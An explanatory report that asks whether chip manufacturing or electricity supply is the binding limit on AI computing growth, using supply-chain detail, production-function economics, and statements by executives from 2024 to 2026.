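# Chip Fabrication or Electricity: What Limits the Growth of AI Computing

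## What goes into a unit of AI computing capacity?

AI computing capacity is the amount of arithmetic that the world's AI hardware can do each second. Companies use it to train AI models and run them for users. It depends on advanced chips, which a handful of factories can make, and on electricity where the chips are installed. Economists call such inputs complements because more of one is of little use without more of the other. The scarcer input limits how fast capacity can grow, and between 2024 and 2026 a number of people in the industry argued that electricity had become the scarcer one.

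The industry counts chips in millions of units and electricity in gigawatts, and testing that argument requires a conversion between them that isn't obvious.

### From wafer to grid connection

Nvidia's B300 is a convenient example of an accelerator, a chip built to do the arithmetic of AI models in parallel. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that Nvidia sold about 540,000 B300s in the third quarter of 2025. Nvidia has since begun shipping a newer generation, Rubin, but according to Epoch AI, it had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

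Nvidia designs the B300 but does not manufacture it. Google, Amazon and AMD also design their own accelerators and outsource the manufacturing, and all four companies use the same manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, nearly all of the world's AI chips pass through TSMC's factories. The main exception is Huawei, which relies on a separate Chinese supply chain because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC.

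The raw material is a wafer, a disk of very pure silicon about 30 centimeters across. The two largest wafer makers, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, are Japanese. TSMC coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects part of the circuit pattern onto it, and etches away or fills in the areas the light marked. It repeats this for dozens of layers. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints features smaller than a virus. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. A finished wafer carries several dozen copies of the processor, called dies, which TSMC tests and cuts apart.

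A processor die can multiply numbers much faster than ordinary memory can deliver them, so with ordinary memory it would sit idle most of the time. The accelerator therefore also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor. HBM is the most expensive component of the accelerator. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it, in their own factories, and ship it to TSMC. TSMC joins the processor and memory into one unit, a step known as advanced packaging. Its version, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), connects two processor dies and eight stacks of memory in a B300.

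Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* divides AI chip supply into processor wafers from TSMC's most advanced production lines, CoWoS packaging, and HBM. "Chip supply" is shorthand for whichever of these is scarcest at the time.

Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta assemble the finished accelerators, ordinary processors, network links and power supplies into servers. Nvidia's standard format puts 72 accelerators in one rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall that takes up about half a square meter of floor. Such a rack draws over 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a rack in a data center that doesn't do AI work, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans can't remove that much heat from such a small space, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates mounted on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to a water circuit, and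 chillers outside the building release the heat into the air.

Most buyers at this stage are very large companies. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Electricity arrives from the grid at high voltage. Transformers step it down, and further equipment converts it to the direct current at around one volt that a chip needs. Each conversion loses some of it as heat. A local utility usually supplies the power, but many operators also build gas-fired plants on site, with turbines from companies such as GE Vernova and Siemens Energy. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, was planned to start on its own gas plant and add a grid connection later. Diesel generators provide backup during outages. A hall counts as energized capacity once it has the cooling and live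 power supply to run chips, and accelerators delivered earlier sit unused until then.

### Watts, watt-hours and FLOP

A watt measures the rate at which a device uses electricity, and a watt-hour is the amount a one-watt device uses in an hour. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* puts the average American household's use at around 29,000 watt-hours a day. That equals a steady draw of about 1,200 watts, less than the 1,400 watts a single B300 draws at full load. Ostrovsky also puts the energy behind a free chatbot's answer to a 100-word message at about 0.6 watt-hours, which a B300 at full load uses in about a second and a half.

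Watts measure the capacity of power plants, transformers and grid connections, while watt-hours measure the energy behind fuel and electricity bills. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, and one gigawatt sustained for a year (8,760 hours) comes to 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). News reports often put gigawatts beside terawatt-hours as if they measured the same thing. Dividing annual terawatt-hours by 8.76 gives the average power in gigawatts, so the two figures can be compared.

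Computation also has a rate and an amount. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed, and total FLOP measures the size of a job. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A speed in FLOP per second means little without the precision of the numbers, because a chip can do roughly twice as many operations when each number has half as many bits. To compare different chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and gives the result in H100-equivalents. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. A B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, or about 5,000 trillion operations a second. These are theoretical top speeds, and real programs run slower by an amount that depends on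 the chip and the job.

### How many accelerators fit in a gigawatt

The B300's 1,400 watts is its thermal design power, roughly the most the chip can draw continuously. The site must also power the rest of the server, the network switches, and the pumps and chillers, and cover losses in voltage conversion. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to get the site's total, an estimate modeled on a data center full of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. At that ratio the chips get 40% of the site's electricity, consistent with Ostrovsky's statement that they get less than half. But elsewhere in its documentation, Epoch calls the total only "roughly twice" the chip power. The difference is large enough that the calculation is worth doing with both figures.

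accelerators per gigawatt = 1,000,000,000 W ÷ (chip power × overhead multiplier)

| For the B300 | Overhead 2.5× | Overhead 2× |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site power per accelerator | 3,500 W | 2,800 W |
| Accelerators in 1 GW | 286,000 | 357,000 |
| The same in H100-equivalents | 722,000 | 902,000 |
| Peak 8-bit FLOP per second | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1.8 × 10²¹ |

A gigawatt powers about 300,000 current accelerators. At the lower of the two rated speeds, they could do as much arithmetic as the training of Grok 4 in about four days. In practice, accelerators run below their rated speed, so it would take longer.

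Figures for real sites and companies are similar. The Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, at one time the largest known AI data center, had about 700,000 H100-equivalents on 1.1 GW, or about 640,000 per gigawatt. OpenAI reported 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or close to 900,000 per gigawatt.

This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Epoch derived OpenAI's chip count from the gigawatts, using much the same arithmetic as above. It also estimates most data centers' computing capacity from their power. The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* starts from the power of the computing equipment, excluding cooling, which raises the number of chips per gigawatt. A company's gigawatt figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes cooling.

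Each new generation of chips does more computation per watt, so a gigawatt supports more computing in 2026 than it did in 2022.

### Stocks and flows

The most common mistake in comparing chips with electricity is confusing flows with stocks. A chip factory produces a flow of accelerators each year, while a power plant with its grid connection adds to a stock, because the same gigawatt remains available year after year. The installed accelerators are also a stock, and this stock is what draws the power.

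Suppose, for illustration, that factories make one million B300s a year and each chip runs for five years. At 3,500 watts per chip, the first year's chips need 3.5 GW. The second year's chips need another 3.5 GW because the first million are still running. Total demand reaches 17.5 GW by the end of the fifth year, then levels off because each new chip can use the power connection of one that retires. Power demand rises fivefold even though chip production stays constant. If production doubled, each year's chips would need 7 GW.

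A year's chip output should therefore be compared with the power that comes online that year, plus whatever power retiring chips free up. Comparing it with the whole grid makes electricity look plentiful. Ostrovsky is right that AI uses only a few percent of American electricity, but we can tell almost nothing from that about whether the next few gigawatts will be ready when the next few hundred thousand chips are. The opposite mistake is to compare the power needs of all existing AI chips with one year's new power plants, which makes electricity look far too scarce.

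AI chip production is growing fast. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found growth of 3.3-fold a year, but it started from 2022 and included the 2023 surge, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold.

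Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI computing capacity tripled during 2025, which means that about two-thirds of the capacity in existence at the end of the year had been sold in the previous twelve months. Retirements hardly matter yet, because the old chips are too few to free much power.

Chip counts are also an imperfect measure of capacity, because models differ in computing power and electricity use. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU accelerators, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, report that the number of chips shipped rose about 65% from the previous quarter while their total computing power doubled, because the mix had shifted to stronger models. Calculating the growth in electricity demand also requires knowing how many watts each model draws.

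Chips also start running some time after they are sold. Epoch AI's sales figures count accelerators that are ready for installation, even if nobody has switched them on, and Epoch AI assumes a three-month lag when it compares sales with running data centers. At the growth rates above, the last quarter of 2025 accounts for more than a fifth of all the AI computing capacity sold up to the end of that year. If the lag is three months, none of that quarter's capacity was running at the end of the year.

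### How much there is now

By the end of 2025, the five largest designers had sold about 20 million AI chips, with a combined computing capacity of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The two numbers are close by coincidence, as weaker chips such as Google's older TPUs offset the stronger ones. The chips' combined theoretical peak is 4 × 10²² operations per second. Running them all at full load would take about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State, or about 24 GW with the lower overhead multiplier.

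Business Today (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, gives 29.6 GW for late 2025, of which chips account for 11.8 GW. The ratio is 2.5, the same multiplier Epoch uses, so the figure probably comes from Epoch. Much of the public discussion relies on this one group's reading of chip companies' accounts. Epoch gives error ranges of about 1.5 times in either direction for most individual entries.

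There is no comparable total for 2026, so the figures here are extrapolated from growth rates. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the latest annual growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold. If that rate held throughout 2026, the year would end with around 50 million H100-equivalents. According to Ostrovsky, data center power needs roughly double each year, so running them would take about 60 GW.

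Estimates of AI's actual energy use are much lower than these gigawatts suggest. Joule Post's *How Much Energy Does an AI Data Center Use?* (2026) cites figures from the research firm Gartner showing that AI servers used 95 TWh in 2025 and will use 175 TWh in 2026, out of 565 TWh for all data centers. Averaged over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is a draw of about 11 GW in 2025 and 20 GW in 2026.

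The 11 GW and 30 GW figures differ for several reasons. The 30 GW figure is for the end of a year in which the stock tripled, while 11 GW is an average over that year. Gartner's category also appears to include servers but not their cooling. Some of the chips were not yet plugged in, and the others did not run at full power all day. It is hard to tell from published data how much each factor contributes. The higher figure is more relevant to a utility, which must be able to meet demand when everything runs at once.

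## What does it mean for one input to be the binding limit?

An input is the binding limit on AI computing if more of it would raise capacity now, while more of the other inputs would add little or nothing. Counting both chips and electricity in gigawatts makes them easier to compare. A gigawatt of chips here means the number that a gigawatt can power, about 300,000 current accelerators.

### Fixed proportions

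The simplest model assumes that every chip needs a fixed amount of power and that the power has no other use. The computing that can run is then the smaller of two numbers:

running capacity = min(chips, power)

AI computing needs chips and power in fixed proportions, a relationship economists call a Leontief production function. Suppose a country owns enough chips to use 12 GW but has energized capacity for only 10 GW. It can run 10 GW of chips, and the other 2 GW sit unused. Another gigawatt of power would let it run another gigawatt of chips, but another gigawatt of chips would also sit unused. An input's shadow price is the value of the extra output that one more unit of it would make possible, so power has a positive shadow price here and chips have a shadow price of zero. If the figures were reversed, an extra chip would be worth everything it could earn, and extra power capacity would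 go unused.

That price can be high. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) estimates that an AI cloud earns $10–12 billion in revenue a year per gigawatt. If the company already owns chips that are idle for lack of power, nearly all of that revenue is the value of the missing power. A gigawatt supplies 8.76 million megawatt-hours (MWh) in a year, so each MWh would be worth roughly $1,100 to $1,400.

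Only the first 2 GW of new power are worth that much. After that the chips run out, and the shadow price of power drops to zero. As long as customers want all the computing on offer, the two shadow prices add up to the value of one running gigawatt, and the scarcer input accounts for all of it. If the country has exactly 12 GW of each, capacity rises only when both are added, so neither one alone is the bottleneck.

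Both shadow prices can also be zero. If customers wanted only 8 GW of computing, neither chips nor power would limit growth. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply, so demand is probably not the limit now.

### Partial substitution

Fixed proportions are only an approximation, because an operator who is short of power has some ways to get more computing out of it.

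The simplest way to use more chips with the same power is to run every chip more slowly. The power a circuit uses for switching is proportional to its clock frequency times the square of its voltage, and a chip with a slower clock can run at a lower voltage. If voltage fell in step with frequency, power would fall with the cube of speed. Cutting each chip's power by a sixth would then slow it by only 6%, and the country with 12 GW of chips and 10 GW of power could do as much computing as about 11.3 GW of chips at full speed, instead of 10 GW. Real savings are smaller because chips have a minimum voltage and leak some current at any speed, and because much of a site's power goes to other equipment.

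An operator can also switch off old chips and give their power to newer ones that do more with each watt. New chips therefore have value even when power is scarce and old chips are plentiful. *Position* (2026), a paper that treats running language models as the production of tokens from energy, makes the more general point that the output of a given set of chips depends on the power available and the efficiency of the system around them.

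Chinese companies substitute in the opposite direction, in effect using more electricity to make up for weaker chips. Huawei lacks access to the most efficient chips, so it links 384 of its own weaker accelerators into one system, the CloudMatrix 384. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, the system has nearly double the computing speed of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack but consumes much more power. China is a real case of the reversed example, since ruima (2025) describes the Chinese bottleneck as converting electricity into computing and the American one as a lack of electricity.

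Economists handle such cases with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function:

running capacity = [a × chips^ρ + (1 − a) × power^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The weight a sets the relative importance of chips. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. As σ approaches zero, the formula approaches the minimum used above. At σ = 1 it becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, in which each input keeps a constant share of total cost however scarce it gets. The table applies the formula to the same illustrative country, with 12 GW of chips, 10 GW of power and a = 0.5. The last two columns give the rate at which capacity rises as one input increases slightly.

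| Elasticity σ | Running capacity (GW) | Gain per extra GW of power | Gain per extra GW of chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 10.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10.6 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 10.9 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 11.0 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

With an elasticity of 0.1, power is still clearly the bottleneck, though extra chips help somewhat. At 0.5, both inputs matter, and which one to call the binding limit is mostly a question of wording.

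Nobody seems to have measured the elasticity for data centers. For the American economy as a whole, *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) found that energy and the combination of capital and labor substitute for each other very little in the short run. It found significant substitution over longer periods, because companies develop energy-saving technology when energy is expensive, as they did after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Something similar probably holds for AI. Operators can save only so much power with the chips they already have, but designers who expect power to be scarce can make chips that use it more efficiently.

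### Electricity's share of the cost

People who doubt that electricity limits AI often point out how little of the cost it makes up. They are right about the cost. Epoch AI models a typical American data center with 1 GW of computing equipment and arrives at about $8.5 billion a year, with the cost of servers and buildings spread over their working lives. The site pays $83.40 per MWh, uses another 14% of power for cooling and other overhead, and runs at 71% of full load on average. Its electricity bill is

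1,000 MW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $83.40 per MWh ≈ $590 million a year

or 7% of the total. If the price of electricity doubled, total cost would therefore rise by about 7%. The share depends on how long the servers last. With a three-year life the site costs about $13 billion a year and electricity is 4.5% of it; with a seven-year life the total is $7 billion and the share 8.4%.

Figures from the manufacturer Foxconn put the share higher. Mujtaba reports in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* that Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, expects a 1 GW data center built on Nvidia's Rubin generation to cost $47 billion and use $1.3 billion of electricity a year, with hardware depreciation at six times the electricity bill. Electricity is then one-seventh of the combined cost of electricity and depreciation. But $1.3 billion for a gigawatt running at full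 power all year is nearly $150 per MWh, well above Epoch AI's average for American industry. With Epoch AI's electricity bill in place of Foxconn's, the share falls back to 7%.

Electricity can be important even if it is a small share of costs. Hulten's theorem is the formal version of the argument that a small share means a small effect. It says that if producers of a good become 1% less efficient, total output falls by 1% times that good's sales as a share of the economy. Baqaee and Farhi (2017) showed in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* that this is accurate only for small changes. They compare electricity with the retailer Walmart. Each had sales of roughly 4% of US GDP, so the theorem implies that an equally large failure at either would do equal damage. But losing electricity would do more damage, because most factories can't run without it, while Walmart's shoppers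 can go to another store.

The general reason is that cost shares change. When a good with few substitutes becomes scarce, its price rises faster than its quantity falls, so its share of spending goes up. Oil sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980 (Baqaee 2025, *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*), so the 1972 share understated oil's importance. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that the oil shocks reduced world output by 0.61%, compared with 0.23% under the simple rule. The rule is exact for changes of any size only in the Cobb-Douglas case, where cost shares are constant.

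Chips and power are much closer to fixed proportions than to Cobb-Douglas. Under Cobb-Douglas, a data center that loses 10% of its electricity would lose about 0.7% of its output, because electricity is 7% of its cost. But if all its chips were running at full load and it cannot slow them down efficiently, it would lose 10% of its output.

The argument from cost share would also rule out chip factories as the binding limit. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* cites estimates by the brokerage Bernstein that chip manufacturers such as TSMC, memory makers and suppliers of chipmaking equipment each receive only 3–4% of the cost of building a data center, or $1–1.2 billion per gigawatt. Transformers account for about 5%. A data center needs all of these to work, so an input's share of the cost doesn't show whether it is the binding limit.

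Another problem with using the electricity bill is that the price on it doesn't reflect scarcity. Market prices equal shadow prices in a competitive market, but regulators largely set American electricity prices, and *Photons = Tokens* (2026) argues that they keep industrial rates below the full cost to society of generating the power. The paper projects that AI in the United States will use 326 TWh in 2028 at a cost of about $23 billion, a small fraction of expected revenue. That figure assumes a price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour ($70 per MWh), and a company still waiting for its grid connection can't buy any electricity at that price.

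Such a company would be willing to pay far more. With idle chips on hand, the figure was $1,100 to $1,400 per MWh. A company that still has to buy the chips and everything else would spend about $8 billion a year on them, according to Epoch AI's figures. That leaves $2–4 billion of revenue to pay for a gigawatt of power, or about $240 to $470 per MWh. This estimate is rough because the two sources may not define a gigawatt in the same way, but it is still at least three times the normal price.

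A small cost share may even make a shortage worse, because a buyer who spends 7% of its budget on electricity won't cut back much when the price doubles.

### Scarce at what price, and by when?

A claim that electricity is scarce needs to specify both a price and a date. At $200 per MWh, utilities and developers could build a great deal of generation with ten years' notice, but with only six months' notice, no power may be available at a particular site. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports waits of up to seven years for power in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market. It argues that developers care far more about "speed-to-power", the time a site needs to get electricity, than about the price. Similarly, a company can outbid others for this year's accelerators, but it can't get a new chip factory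 built by next spring at any price.

Delays to an AI data center forgo a lot of revenue. At the revenue Pandey and colleagues estimate, opening a 400 MW data center six months early would bring in an extra $2–2.4 billion. They put the installed cost of aeroderivative turbines, which are jet engines adapted to generate power on the ground, at $1,700–2,000 per kilowatt. Enough turbines for 400 MW would cost $680–800 million before spares and fuel, or about a third of the revenue from those six months. Revenue isn't profit, and the chips still have to arrive on time, but the difference helps explain why companies accept expensive power from their own generators.

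Scarcity can also be confined to certain hours. Grids have to meet the highest demand of the year, so much of their capacity is idle the rest of the time. Latitude Media reports that researchers at Duke University found room for more than 100 GW of extra capacity on the grid if large users were flexible about when they draw power. The shadow price of grid capacity would be very high for a few peak hours and close to zero in the others. A data center that could slow its chips during peak hours would get connected sooner but lose some computing.

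### Why the bottleneck moves

Suppose that utilities in the illustrative country respond to the shortage by adding 3 GW of power. Capacity rises only from 10 to 12 GW, because there are no chips to use the last gigawatt. Chips now have the positive shadow price, and further growth depends on chip factories.

Long lead times probably make these swings wider. Many companies notice the same shortage and order at about the same time, so the new supply arrives together some years later. Companies with good foresight would order chips and power in matching amounts, so neither would be in surplus, and the cost of getting more of both would limit growth.

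More than one input may be limiting growth at once. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* found that supplies of gas turbines, transformers and advanced chips had all tightened over the previous year. But an input can become slower and more expensive to get and still arrive before the others, in which case it isn't the binding limit.

"Chips" and "power" are also broad categories, and the Leontief formula can take the minimum over any number of essential inputs. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, names logic (the processors), memory and power. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on the footprint of AI-generated video, notes that four AI chip designers already take nearly all of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory.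 Making more of either requires new factories. Advanced processor production looked less limiting in 2025 because AI used a smaller share of it, so AI chip designers could presumably get more by outbidding makers of phones and laptops. The paper projects that this share will rise considerably as AI chips move to a newer manufacturing process.

The limit on power has also moved along the supply chain. A shortage of transmission lines kept some developers from getting a grid connection in time, so they ordered gas turbines for their own sites. Lead times for aeroderivative turbines then grew to between 18 and 36 months. According to Pandey and colleagues, the parts in shortest supply are the turbine blades, which use exotic nickel alloys, and the heat-resistant ceramic cores. New on-site power therefore depends in part on a few specialized metal and ceramics suppliers.

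### How to tell which input binds

Nobody publishes shadow prices, so the identification of a bottleneck has to rely on indirect evidence.

In the Leontief model, an unused stock of one input means that another input is scarce. CSIS relies partly on this reasoning when it says that the largest cloud companies can't power the chips they already own. But idle chips don't always indicate a power shortage, because the normal installation lag keeps many new chips switched off even where power is available. A lack of idle chips doesn't rule out a shortage either, because a company that knows it can't get power will order fewer chips.

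Unused electricity is similarly hard to interpret. *Photons = Tokens* calculates that the available energy could support 44,500 tokens per person per day. AI produced about 125 in 2024, and the paper concludes that the deployment of hardware was the limit. But the gap would be just as wide if customers had wanted few tokens, or if the energy had been where no data center could connect to it.

Queues for grid connections are another common piece of evidence. Works in Progress reports that the median American power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Data centers that want to buy power wait in separate queues. The length of a queue can be very misleading, because a request costs little and developers file the same project with several utilities. The utility AEP Ohio had requests for 35 GW in mid-2024, but the developers behind 68% of that capacity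 didn't control any land to build on, which leaves about 11 GW. Pandey and colleagues estimate that requests across the United States came to roughly a terawatt, about three-quarters of the combined capacity of the country's power plants. Waiting times for projects that get built are better evidence, though a slow approval process can lengthen those too.

Unusual profits are an imperfect guide to which input is scarce, because they often go to someone other than whoever controls it. A utility with regulated prices can't raise them when connections are scarce, so the gain goes to the owner of a site that already has one. A chip manufacturer may hold its prices steady for the sake of long-term customers and leave the extra profit to the chip designer. The price of old accelerators is more informative. If power were the only limit, owners would be replacing inefficient chips to free up power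 for new ones, and the old chips should be cheap. According to the description of Patel's interview, from March 2026, an Nvidia H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier, which suggests that chips were scarce too.

What buyers pay for speed is probably the best evidence, because they are spending real money. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) reports prices of up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year for large amounts of computing available within months, compared with about $12 billion at ordinary rental rates. That premium is for chips that are already installed and powered, so it can't be divided between the chips and the power. In Memphis, xAI paid a premium for power alone. Faced with a long wait for the grid, it rented truck-mounted gas generators whose electricity cost far more per unit than power from a large plant. That extra cost is a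 direct measure of what power was worth to xAI at that site while it waited.

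## Did electricity overtake chips as the bottleneck between 2024 and 2026?

Electricity overtook chips as the bottleneck for some of the largest American cloud companies in 2025, though they were mainly short of finished buildings with a live power supply. In 2026, chips and memory became so scarce again that power was no longer the only limit. The public debate was hard to follow because people used "power" to refer to several different shortages, and nearly everyone involved had a financial stake in the answer.

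### The warnings of 2024

At a Bosch conference in early 2024, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI developer xAI, recalled the chip shortage of 2023 and predicted that step-down transformers would run short next, followed by electricity. His forecast was that by 2025 companies "just can't find enough electricity to run all the chips," according to New Atlas' *Elon Musk*, which printed his remarks.

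Musk wasn't a neutral forecaster. Tesla sells batteries to utilities, and he pointed out that electric cars need the same transformers. He also said in an interview on April 8, 2024, summarized in BTW Media's *Elon Musk says electricity is key constraint for AI development*, that a lack of advanced chips was holding up the training of Grok 2, a model from his AI company, xAI.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's CEO, made a similar forecast ten days later in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Mark Zuckerberg*. He said that for some years even companies with plenty of money couldn't buy as many GPUs as they wanted, but that the shortage was easing. He expected companies to spend far more on data centers as a result, and said that well before this spending stopped making sense, "you're going to run into energy constraints." He was thinking of permits, because new power plants and transmission lines that cross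 other people's land need government approval and take years. When Patel asked whether a trillion dollars would solve the problem, Zuckerberg answered that the problem was time.

He also said that Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy, but he was talking about how many chips a company can put in one place. Data centers then typically drew 50 to 150 megawatts, and he thought a one-gigawatt site was some years off. Meta expected to own about 350,000 GPUs by the end of the year, though its two largest training clusters had only 22,000 to 24,000 each. A company could evidently power a large number of chips in 2024 as long as it spread them over many sites.

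### Chips without a building

By the summer of 2025, executives said they were already short of power. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in July that "the single biggest constraint is power" and that chips were a constraint "off and on," according to CIO Dive. He expected the situation to take several quarters to improve.

He was less definite three months later. Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?* quotes him as saying on October 30 that across the industry "maybe the bottleneck is power" and that "at some point, it may move to chips." Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had added 3.8 GW of power capacity in the previous twelve months, which The Stack reports brought its total to twice the 2022 level.

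Jassy's explanation was probably true. At the time of the July statement, AWS had $195 billion of signed contracts that it had yet to fulfill, 25% more than a year before. The explanation was also convenient, because a cloud company that is growing more slowly than investors hoped would rather blame a lack of capacity than a lack of customers.

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, made the most famous statement on the BG2 podcast around the beginning of November 2025. According to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, he was asked whether the world might have too much computing capacity in two or three years. He replied that Microsoft's biggest problem was power, and that a company short of power could have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in."

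In the longer quotation in Tom's Hardware, Nadella describes the power problem as "the ability to get the builds done fast enough close to power." He says Microsoft lacked "warm shells," which are data center buildings that have power and cooling but no servers yet. He did not say that America, or even Microsoft, had run out of electricity. Spare generation in one state would not have helped if the chips were waiting for a building in another.

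He also had a reason to talk about scarcity, since the question was really whether companies like his were overbuilding. Still, his admission that expensive hardware is sitting in storage is more believable because it's an awkward one for a chief executive to make. He didn't say how many chips were involved.

### The claims of 2026

Two statements made a week apart in January 2026 contradicted each other. The first came from C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, on the company's January 15 earnings call (TSMC, 2026). TSMC was about to spend $52–56 billion in one year, mostly on new factories and equipment, and Wei said he was "very nervous" about whether the demand was real. A Citigroup analyst asked whether a shortage of electricity for data centers might be an obstacle.

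Wei said he had asked one of the cloud companies the same question. It told him that it had started work on its power supply five or six years earlier, that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck," and that he should fix that before worrying about anything else. TSMC had also checked the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling systems, and had found no problem so far.

This evidence is secondhand, and it comes from a company that Wei didn't name. That company had a strong motive to say wafers were the problem, since it would benefit from a larger supply while TSMC would bear most of the loss from building too many factories. The detail about planning is also a little hard to believe, because five or six years before January 2026 was 2020 or 2021, before ChatGPT, when no cloud company can have been planning for AI demand on this scale. But Wei had good reason to check. He said he had spent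 three or four months questioning the cloud companies and had also gone through their finances.

Musk gave the opposite answer at the World Economic Forum in Davos the following week. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that electrical power was the limiting factor and that "very soon," perhaps later that year, the industry would produce "more chips than we can turn on," except in China, where power is growing much faster. In 2024 he had expected chip production to exceed the available power in 2025. In January 2026 he still expected this to happen soon, so by his own account there was still enough power to run the chips being made.

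Some analysts thought the emphasis on power was wrong. Epoch AI argued that people overstate the American power problem, and its cost figures suggest that AI companies can afford very expensive electricity. That is a good argument that they will find some power, but a weaker one that they will find it by a given month. In March 2026, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis listed three bottlenecks: processors, memory and power.

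Complaints about chips became more common over the following months. In June, eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) described shortages of memory and advanced packaging that affected ordinary companies' access to GPUs and their cloud computing prices. On July 30, Jassy told investors that Amazon would be short of capacity throughout 2026 and probably 2027. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported that Amazon had raised its planned spending for the year to $220 billion because memory and other components had become so expensive.

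Complaints about power returned in the autumn. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) quotes Morgan Stanley analysts who wrote that there were "more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them." They expected American developers to have about a third less electricity through 2028 than the chips sold in that period would need. Bryant notes that Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, now also in the AI business, wants to put processors into orbit to get around such obstacles. This gives Musk another reason to stress them.

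Some in the industry saw more than one bottleneck. *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026) reports that research firms at a SEMICON West trade fair forum in October described limits that extended beyond chips to the grid, construction speed, immature technology and funding.

Wei hadn't changed his mind either. On October 15, he said that the gap between demand and supply was still large, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (Zheng, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. TSMC was expanding, but its customers kept raising their orders, and he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

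Morgan Stanley and Wei can both be right, because they were probably talking about different years. In January, Wei said that TSMC now starts working with customers at least two to three years ahead. Customers who asked for more wafers in October 2026 mostly wanted chips for 2027 and later, when they expected to have buildings for them. Chips made that month had to go into whatever buildings were ready.

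### Idle chips and late buildings

If electricity is a tighter limit than chip supply, unused chips should accumulate while they wait for power. Satya Nadella said this had happened at Microsoft, and CSIS says the same of the largest cloud companies in general. Neither gives a count, and a count would be hard to interpret because some delay between delivery and installation is normal.

Suppose that the stock of chips triples in a year, as AI computing capacity did in 2025, and that every chip starts running a fixed time after its sale. The chips running today are then the ones that companies had already bought by that much earlier, so

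idle share = 1 − 3^(−delay in years)

With Epoch AI's assumed delay of three months, 24% of all the chips ever sold are idle even though nothing has gone wrong. If late buildings stretch the delay to six months, the share rises to 42%. A warehouse full of accelerators could therefore be a sign of either the normal delay or late buildings. We would need to know how long the chips had been there to tell which, and cloud companies don't publish that.

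A company short of buildings may have no idle chips. Amazon typically buys servers and network equipment only "a few months" before a data center opens, according to Bryant. If the building is late, Amazon presumably orders later, and the chips go to a buyer that has room for them. Microsoft may have ordered earlier than Amazon. As long as some buyer has room, a shortage of buildings at one company doesn't leave chips unused worldwide.

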